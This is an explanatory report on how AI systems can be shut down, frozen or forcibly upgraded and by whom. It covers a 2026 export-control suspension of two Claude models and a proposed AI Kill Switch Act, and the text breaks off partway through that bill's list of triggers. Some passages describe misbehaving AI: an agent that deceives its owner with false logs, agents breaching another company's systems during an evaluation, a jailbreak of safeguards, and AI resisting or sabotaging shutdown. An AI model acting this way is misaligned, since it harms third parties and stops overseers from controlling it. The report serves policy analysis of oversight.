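# Mandatory shutdown and forced upgrades of AI systems, and the control left to owners

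## How a running AI system can be stopped, frozen or changed, and by whom

A mandatory shutdown stops an AI system on the order of someone other than its owner or operator. A forced upgrade leaves the system running but changes its model, safeguards or software in a way that the owner, operator or user did not choose and cannot easily refuse. Governments, developers and hardware makers already hold some of these powers, and some of them want more. In June 2026, a United States export-control directive led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw two of them from all customers. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed standing powers to order shutdowns.

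A running AI system can be interfered with at several separate places, and different people control them. Newspapers and bills usually use the term "kill switch", but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), nobody has a single switch that turns AI off, because powerful systems run across many computers.

### What runs when a model answers

A large language model is a set of files containing numbers, called model weights, that hold what the model learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define the model's behaviour. The weights produce answers only when somebody loads them into the memory of specialised chips, usually in a data centre, and runs a serving program. That program turns the user's text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text.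 It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. An account system checks the user's identity, counts the requests and sends the bill.

Most customers do not run the model themselves. Their software sends it requests over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), and uses the replies. A chatbot displays the reply, while an agent, meaning a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, acts on it by sending an email, placing an order or changing a database. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), emphasizes this division between the model and the software that uses its replies. A model asked to send an email produces only a request to send one, and an ordinary program with access to the mail account then sends it. Whoever controls that program can therefore halt the agent by revoking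 a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, even if the model keeps producing text.

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, while an open-weight model's developer publishes them for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes steps in between: access through one application only (Midjourney v7), access through an API (Claude 4), and access through an API that also lets customers train the model further (GPT-5). Its examples of models with downloadable weights are Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. Most such models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data.

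The host of an AI model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the host can do none of these things to a copy that somebody else has downloaded.

### The points of intervention and who holds them

Perez lists six sites at which somebody can halt a running agent. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, arrange a similar set as a ladder that ends with the electricity grid. With the finer controls of a hosted service added, the chain looks like this:

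| Point | Who holds it | What a stop there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One request, session or account | The provider of a hosted model; the operator, for its own agents | Other accounts and credentials the agent has obtained |
| One capability or tool | The developer, for the model's outputs; the operator, for the tools its program may use | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route |
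| The operator's program | The operator or its cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The whole model | The developer or other provider that hosts it | Copies on other people's machines; instructions already issued |
| The data centre and its network links | The data-centre operator; network companies | An unwilling or unreachable operator; any network path left open |
| The chips | A chip maker or regulator, if the chips contain a lock | Chips without one, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
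| The power supply | The utility, the grid operator or the data centre | Backup power; computers in another country |

Some narrow controls are already on sale. MuleSoft, a part of the software company Salesforce, offers a tool that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios reports the vendor's own claim that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. Their readiness assumes that the operator cooperates, and none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

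Controls towards the bottom of the chain are cruder and slower. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a runaway system could operate from many inconspicuous sites too small to have trained it. They also cite two recent events in which on-site backup generation kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system quickly. Controls inside chips are even less mature. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technological hurdle to restrictions at data-centre level but put restrictions built into hardware in their lowest class of readiness.

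Stopping one part of an AI system often leaves another part running. If the developer stops the model, the customer's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. The model also keeps serving everyone else when an operator shuts down its own program. Stopping any part of the system cannot recall a message already sent or reverse a payment already made. Perez found no law in force that provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none that covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the chips or the power supply. A capable system may also resist being stopped, a problem researchers call corrigibility.

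### From throttling to deletion

Whoever can intervene in an AI system at a given point usually has several options, which vary widely in severity. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) catalogues these options for hosted models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would also let officials begin with milder steps.

A developer can throttle a system, or slow it down, by capping the number of prompts per hour, users or applications, or by giving the model less computing power. It can also restrict what the system does or whom it serves by blocking particular users, filtering out dangerous outputs such as malware, shortening the text that the model can take into account, or barring it from outside tools. The developer can lift these limits as easily as it imposed them. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous skill changes its weights, so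 the developer can restore the old model only from a saved copy of the old weights. O'Brien and colleagues caution that one common retraining method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability to produce them.

A suspension temporarily withdraws access but leaves the system intact. A rollback returns the service to an earlier version or a backup system, and a replacement runs the same service on a different model. Whoever holds the saved weights can reverse all three, but the customer of a hosted model never holds them. A shutdown ends all operation, though a developer that keeps the weights can restart the model. Deletion destroys the weights and is the only one of these steps that cannot be reversed, provided that no other copy exists.

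The effects on customers may last longer than the measure itself. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, when few other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to withdraw a model once customers had built on it.

Whoever freezes an AI system lets it keep running but forbids further training or alteration, and has the weights and records preserved so that an investigator can later examine the system as it was. Customers may also want a model frozen, because software tested against one version can misbehave with the next. A freeze can conflict with a fast stop, because cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs. It also leaves known faults in place for as long as the frozen system runs.

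A forced upgrade is one that somebody else chose and the owner had no practical way to decline. It may repair a dangerous fault or remove a feature that the owner paid for, and often it does both.

### What a person can own

People who say they own an AI system may hold its weights, the hardware the weights run on, or a device with AI inside it. Often they have only a contract for a service. Even ownership of the weights is legally uncertain, and most people who "own" weights hold a copy under a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the usual open-source licences are copyright licences, but that no settled precedent establishes that copyright covers weights. It may well not, since copyright requires a human author.

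A company can also offer the same model both as downloadable weights and as a managed service. Alibaba, for example, publishes weights of its Qwen models and sells access to Qwen through its cloud business. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that an operator that downloads the weights and runs them itself does not buy the managed service. The operator therefore does not depend on the seller to keep that service running.

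A freight broker with eight employees might use an AI assistant to read customers' emails and book lorries. If the assistant runs on a hosted model, the broker owns its booking software and records but uses the model under a contract. It can switch off its assistant at any time, but it cannot keep the model running longer than the developer, or a government with power over the developer, allows. It may also find one morning that a different version has replaced the model. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how the June 2026 order cut off British users without warning, although no British authority was involved.

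Suppose the broker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers. The developer can no longer withdraw or alter that copy, and the broker can freeze it for as long as it likes. The cloud company can still close the account, but the broker can then move its copy to another provider. If the broker buys a machine for the back office, the cloud company loses its control as well. Outside control is then limited to the electricity supply, a court or regulator that can give the broker an order, and the chip maker if the chips contain a remote lock. Stopping a local machine remotely requires a channel into it, and fails if the user disables that channel. The broker also has to watch for misuse and repair faults itself, because nobody else does.

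The broker owns its delivery van outright, but the manufacturer may keep a remote connection that lets it change the driver-assistance software overnight. Owning the van therefore doesn't give the broker full control over how it behaves, and the broker may notice a change only when the van brakes differently.

### A switch in somebody else's hands

The argument for outside control is that owners cannot always be relied on. Colgan and colleagues constructed a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model for private use, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in leased data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and feeds the firm false logs, so the owner sees nothing wrong. The developer has no operational control over the altered agent. In other cases the owner knows about the harm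 and profits from it.

Some evidence suggests that harmful AI systems usually keep running. Perez had two language models code incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop had been possible, those involving fraud or biased scoring mostly lacked a person with the legal authority to intervene, while those involving vehicles, robots or agents mostly lacked the technical means. A database of harms leaves out systems that were stopped in time, so the figure is a poor guide to how often stops succeed overall. The distinction between missing authority and missing means is more useful, because a new legal power would fix only a lack of authority.

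The same switch can also do harm. The wrong person may use it. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The switch may also fail when somebody needs it, or work as designed but cut off people who did nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications built on a model and, in certain industries, lead to deaths. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione, the head of a security company, adds that small firms are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models, so the imaginary broker would suffer more than a large competitor with several suppliers.

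Exempting some users from a restriction spares them harm but can leave a gap for attackers. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a developer limits prompts for everybody except approved customers such as emergency services. In a second incident, the developer considers the same exemption but rejects it because attackers could break into the approved accounts and continue the attack. No technical refinement removes the choice between leaving that gap and harming innocent users. Somebody has to make it, often quickly and on poor evidence.

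How much an owner has to fear from such a power, and how much the public gains, depends on six questions.

- **Who decides?** It may be a minister, a court, a developer or a manufacturer, and the decision may rest on expert advice or on none.
- **On what trigger?** The threshold can be proven harm, a risk or a mere alarm. At OpenAI, responders to a serious alert must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so that doubt leads to a stop.
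- **Who executes the order?** Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as Anadolu Agency reports, the government would give the order and the company would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals dwell on the decision and neglect the execution.
- **What review is there?** An appeal is worth much less if it comes after the event and the measure stays in force meanwhile.
- **Who pays?** A stop costs the operator its service and the customers their work, whether or not either was at fault.
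- **How does the system return?** Somebody must say what repair or proof is enough, and who judges it. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI; seven contained a binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

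## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this licensing order the first known use of American export-control powers against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. The public version came back nearly three weeks later with a stricter filter, and by then Anthropic had made commitments to the government about unreleased models.

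### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better than every other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have the same capabilities.

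Officials were already uneasy about who had access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. It cites a Washington Post report that the administration suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Other accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any ties. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

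Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent) and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Accounts of these events conflict. In *The Once and Future Fable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a Financial Times report that Jassy discussed only broader worries about AI, and an anonymous source who told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

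On Friday 12 June, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Herrera and Nolan put the deadline at 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and both models were offline by 10 pm. Anthropic carried out the whole shutdown itself, under threat of criminal and civil penalties.

The order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the service. Because the order took effect immediately, the company could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone. Its other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The department probably foresaw that all users would lose access, since Mowshowitz cites the Wall Street Journal for official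 confirmation that the control was intended to force a complete takedown.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington over the following days, but the talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick first eased them in a second letter on Friday 26 June. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the user was an organisation on an attached list, one of its foreign employees, or a foreign employee of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited. Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

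### How export-control law became an off switch

Governments use export controls to keep goods and know-how with military uses away from adversaries. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how a system designed for cargo could apply to a chatbot.

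The regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods, so a person can export something by revealing it. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

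Before controlling something new, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. The bureau can skip both steps by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company alone to have a licence from the moment it receives the letter. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick used the same instrument against Anthropic. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes his instruction that "until further notice" the company must apply for an individually validated licence before any export of either model, including deemed exports, to any destination or any foreign person. In principle, Anthropic could have applied for permission customer by customer, but this was impractical for a product with users all over the world.

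Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the risk some basis in fact, but knows of no precedent for turning a rule about particular countries into a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever the purpose.

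The most doubtful step is the claim that using a model over the internet exports it. Both models were hosted, so their weights never left Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein asks what the government could be controlling. If it is the weights, the law fits well, but the control would affect only foreign employees of Anthropic, not ordinary users. Those employees may be the researchers needed to repair the fault. If it is dangerous answers, the government can argue that instructions for a cyberattack are "technology" because they are information necessary for using a controlled item. That would justify blocking only those answers. A ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were also too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

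However, the bureau itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote access. The bill suggests that the bureau does not already have this power.

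Lawyers disagree about how much this weakens the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also violate the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter and before its legal grounds were public, thought the framework was at least plausible on its face. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the authority looks broad but is unsettled in practice, because lawmakers wrote it for things that cross borders and a hosted model stays where it is.

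### Notice, reasons and review

An order of this kind involves very little procedure. Anthropic had at most 90 minutes' warning. Bloomberg's copy of the letter cites statutes but contains no explanation of why the restriction was necessary, and Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

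On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in Washington over the order. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion claimed that the order had cut off its developers in Canada and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company cannot win back ground lost during a suspension. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. The controls were lifted a week later, and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so its case ended without a ruling on whether the order was legal.

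Anthropic was not a party to that suit and chose to negotiate. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would probably win if a court ever ruled on the merits, but he expected the government to invoke the 2018 Act to oppose such a ruling. A lawsuit would also have reduced the chance of a political settlement. Anthropic had just filed papers for a stock-market listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and every week without its best models helped its rivals. A developer in that position has strong reasons to accept terms even if it thinks the order is unlawful.

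### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the government's case on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he described a bypass of the guardrails that separated the consumer model from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass that lets somebody operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious, and added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Sacks presented all this as what he believed to be true after conversations inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

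Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a much milder description that Friday. It said the technique consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few known, minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Nobody had yet found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic thought it unlikely that any developer could protect a model against every narrower jailbreak.

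By 30 June Anthropic had reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the company's first statement. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tried on the exploit reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

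The company ran these tests on its own product during a dispute about that product. Katie Moussouris, an outsider who runs the firm Luta Security, did see the Amazon report. She told the Wall Street Journal that this sort of information is far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Mowshowitz summarises her later public response as harsher. The researchers had used code written to be insecure, and Fable 5 did no better on it than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

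Showing that weaker models can match what Fable 5 did in the demonstration doesn't establish what else the same technique might have extracted from it. Mowshowitz, who raises this objection himself, proposes testing the technique on real, unrepaired software in which Mythos found an exploit that weaker models could not, to see whether somebody using it on Fable 5 can find the exploit too. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it published use the easy examples from the report. The administration published no technical finding.

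Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Mowshowitz cites The Verge's view that Semafor had confused the June order with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

### Whether Anthropic refused

Sacks wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that "Dario refused" (New Kerala, 2026). By his account, the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort, and would lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the fault. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed a loss of trust on the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

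Anthropic neither confirms nor denies a refusal in its two published statements. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that there was no sign before the demand that officials saw Fable 5 as a national-security threat, and that Anthropic spent the time arguing that the jailbreak was trivial. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. So it seems fairly clear that the company declined to withdraw Fable 5 before it had to.

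The charge that Anthropic "refused to fix" the problem is harder to sustain, because the only request it could have met on Friday afternoon was to switch the model off. Anthropic needed more than two weeks of work with the government to relaunch with a filter against this one technique, and nobody could have built and tested that filter in 90 minutes. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were also insisting on guardrails that no one could bypass, which many security specialists believe no developer can currently build.

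### What came back on 1 July

Customers got back a changed Fable 5, with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says it blocks the technique that Amazon reported over 99 per cent of the time, but this figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had found inadequate.

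Anthropic concedes that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company had already set its earlier classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. For customers, the new filter was a forced upgrade, made under government pressure.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users complained within days of the relaunch that the model had become worse. The complaints are plausible, since a programmer whose harmless request triggers the filter now gets an older model's answer. But complaints alone cannot establish that Fable 5 had deteriorated in any other way. Showing that would require running the same tasks on the model before and after the suspension, with blocked requests counted separately.

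According to the broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the power to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic published its own, longer list. It will give government evaluators early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, and will lend them staff during testing. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. It says these commitments partly continue nearly two years of cooperation. Anthropic made the commitments, which may well be sensible, while its main product was under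 an order that one cabinet secretary could maintain or renew. Bove lists another shutdown among the risks to the company's stock-market plans.

### What customers, resellers and allies lost

The suspension affected businesses that had not been accused of anything, and how much each one lost depended on how deeply it had built the models into its systems. Someone using a chat window could switch to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig was more concerned about software that called Fable 5 automatically, including products set to adopt the newest Claude model. Its lawyers advised clients to trace every such connection, find out which foreign employees or contractors could reach the models through it, and record when access stopped and what replaced it. The replacement also needed checking, because a customer contract or an industry rule might require a company to validate a new model before using it.

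Cloud companies that resell Claude waited longer for access to return than Anthropic's direct customers did. On 30 June Anthropic promised only that access through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would return as quickly as possible, and DeepLearning.AI reports that it returned soon after. Amazon's researchers had found the fault and its chief executive had discussed AI risks with the Treasury, but its cloud business also lost a product and its investment of at least $13 billion was put at risk. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched".

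Foreign users had the least recourse. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, was among those shut out. Allied governments had been relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

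Several foreign politicians saw the suspension as a warning about depending on other countries for technology. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a candidate for president, wrote that a country which does so "can be unplugged overnight". The suspension came just before a G7 summit in France, while Canada and European states were already trying to reduce their reliance on American suppliers. Just Security points to a memorandum that the White House had issued a week earlier, which requires national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The US government had therefore recognized the risk to itself before it made Anthropic disable systems that allied governments relied on.

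Buying from a different American company would not have removed this exposure, because the same department could send that company a letter too. A foreign government could avoid it by using a model developed at home, or by running downloaded weights on its own machines, if it was willing to accept a less capable system.

### Whether the order was justified

Much of the argument for the order rests on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and a trusted partner then reported a way round the safeguards. Officials could not know within hours how far the bypass went, and reassurance came mainly from the company selling the product. The government can reverse a mistaken suspension within weeks, whereas nobody can recall an exploit once criminals have copied it. Mowshowitz, who thinks the claims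 against Fable 5 were nonsense, agrees that the White House needs to be able to take such a model offline and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. He says Anthropic should have complied first and argued later, so that developers get used to doing so before a better-founded request arrives.

That reasoning supports a short pause of Fable 5, but the order went much further. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber abilities that the jailbreak supposedly unlocked, so organisations using that model to repair their software lost a defensive tool. The order shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff, and it lasted for weeks after the company had removed the immediate danger by switching everything off. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, found it baffling that officials would relax controls on advanced chips for China while denying Anthropic's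 models to close allies.

Critics also suspected that the administration had singled out a company it disliked. Anthropic was in litigation with the Pentagon over a separate contract dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Sacks denied any link to the earlier dispute. Motive is difficult to prove either way, and without stated reasons, no one could dispel the suspicion. On 18 June, Representative Liccardo's office told Lutnick in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) that the action concerned one model but raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

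On the published evidence, suspending the models for a few days as a precaution was defensible, but the breadth of the order was not. The government may hold evidence it has not released, but if the process lets it withhold that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether an order is sound or arbitrary.

### OpenAI's models, and the rules since

OpenAI was treated similarly, but more mildly. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. The company agreed to a limited first release but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The charge that officials were interested only in Anthropic is therefore too simple. But OpenAI received a request before launch, and no customer lost a model already in use, whereas Anthropic received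 a legal order three days after launch.

Neither company was dealing with an established procedure. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government, including up to 30 days of testing before release. But Mowshowitz points out that the testing scheme was not due to start until 31 July. Anthropic could not have used it in time for Fable 5.

Amodei's essay of 10 June, "Policy on the AI Exponential", called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Where the testing found unacceptable risks, the government should have the power "to block or deter deployment", with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government blocked the models two days later without the assessment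 or protection he had proposed. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the outcome. Anthropic repeated the request in its statement on the order and again when the models returned. The statement asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic is drafting the closest thing to a standard so far with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The draft does not bind any official, and it comes from a company that had just been subject to an order.

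The controls ended without a public rule on when the department may issue such a letter. Mayer Brown suggested at the time that the bureau could publish technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which abilities trigger a control. Kessler's testimony in July suggests that the bureau saw nothing to correct in how it had acted. That same month, members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to create a shutdown power specifically for AI.

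## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also require the largest companies to keep the technical means to obey. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and to a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. The bill's text may not cover either event.

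### The breach of Hugging Face

During an internal evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" to measure their cyber abilities. One of the models involved had not yet been released.

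The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it then moved to contain them. On 12 July, an official with the power to shut down any model in the country would not have known which company to contact.

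The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before anyone outside the two companies could have read about the attack. The breach therefore cannot have prompted the text, though it gave the sponsors an occasion for the bill.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill would impose duties on companies that operate a covered AI system, or a product that contains one, and offer that technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

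These figures are starting values. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' abilities and how their weights are made available.

The definition also covers companies that don't develop models. A software company that earns $500 million from a product built on somebody else's model would need its own switch, and so would a cloud company that earns as much from reselling somebody else's model. The imaginary freight broker would have no duties, but it would lose its booking assistant if the government shut down the model that the assistant runs on.

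The revenue test is flawed because it counts revenue from "such technology", which could mean each model separately or all of a company's large models together. On the first reading, any new model would be exempt because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, launched in June 2026, would have been exempt until at least January 2027. The second reading makes much more sense for a bill about the most advanced systems, and it would also cover unreleased models. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. CISA would need to settle early whether unreleased models are covered, because a company's most capable model is often one it is still testing.

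The bill does not cover published model weights, according to its sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, who calls them "a difficult problem" in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If a company also sells hosted access to a model with published weights, the bill would require only that the company be able to stop that service.

The bill has a similar gap for privately licensed copies. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the firm running the altered model would probably earn too little from it to be covered. The developer would be covered but could not stop the copy.

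### What would trigger an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
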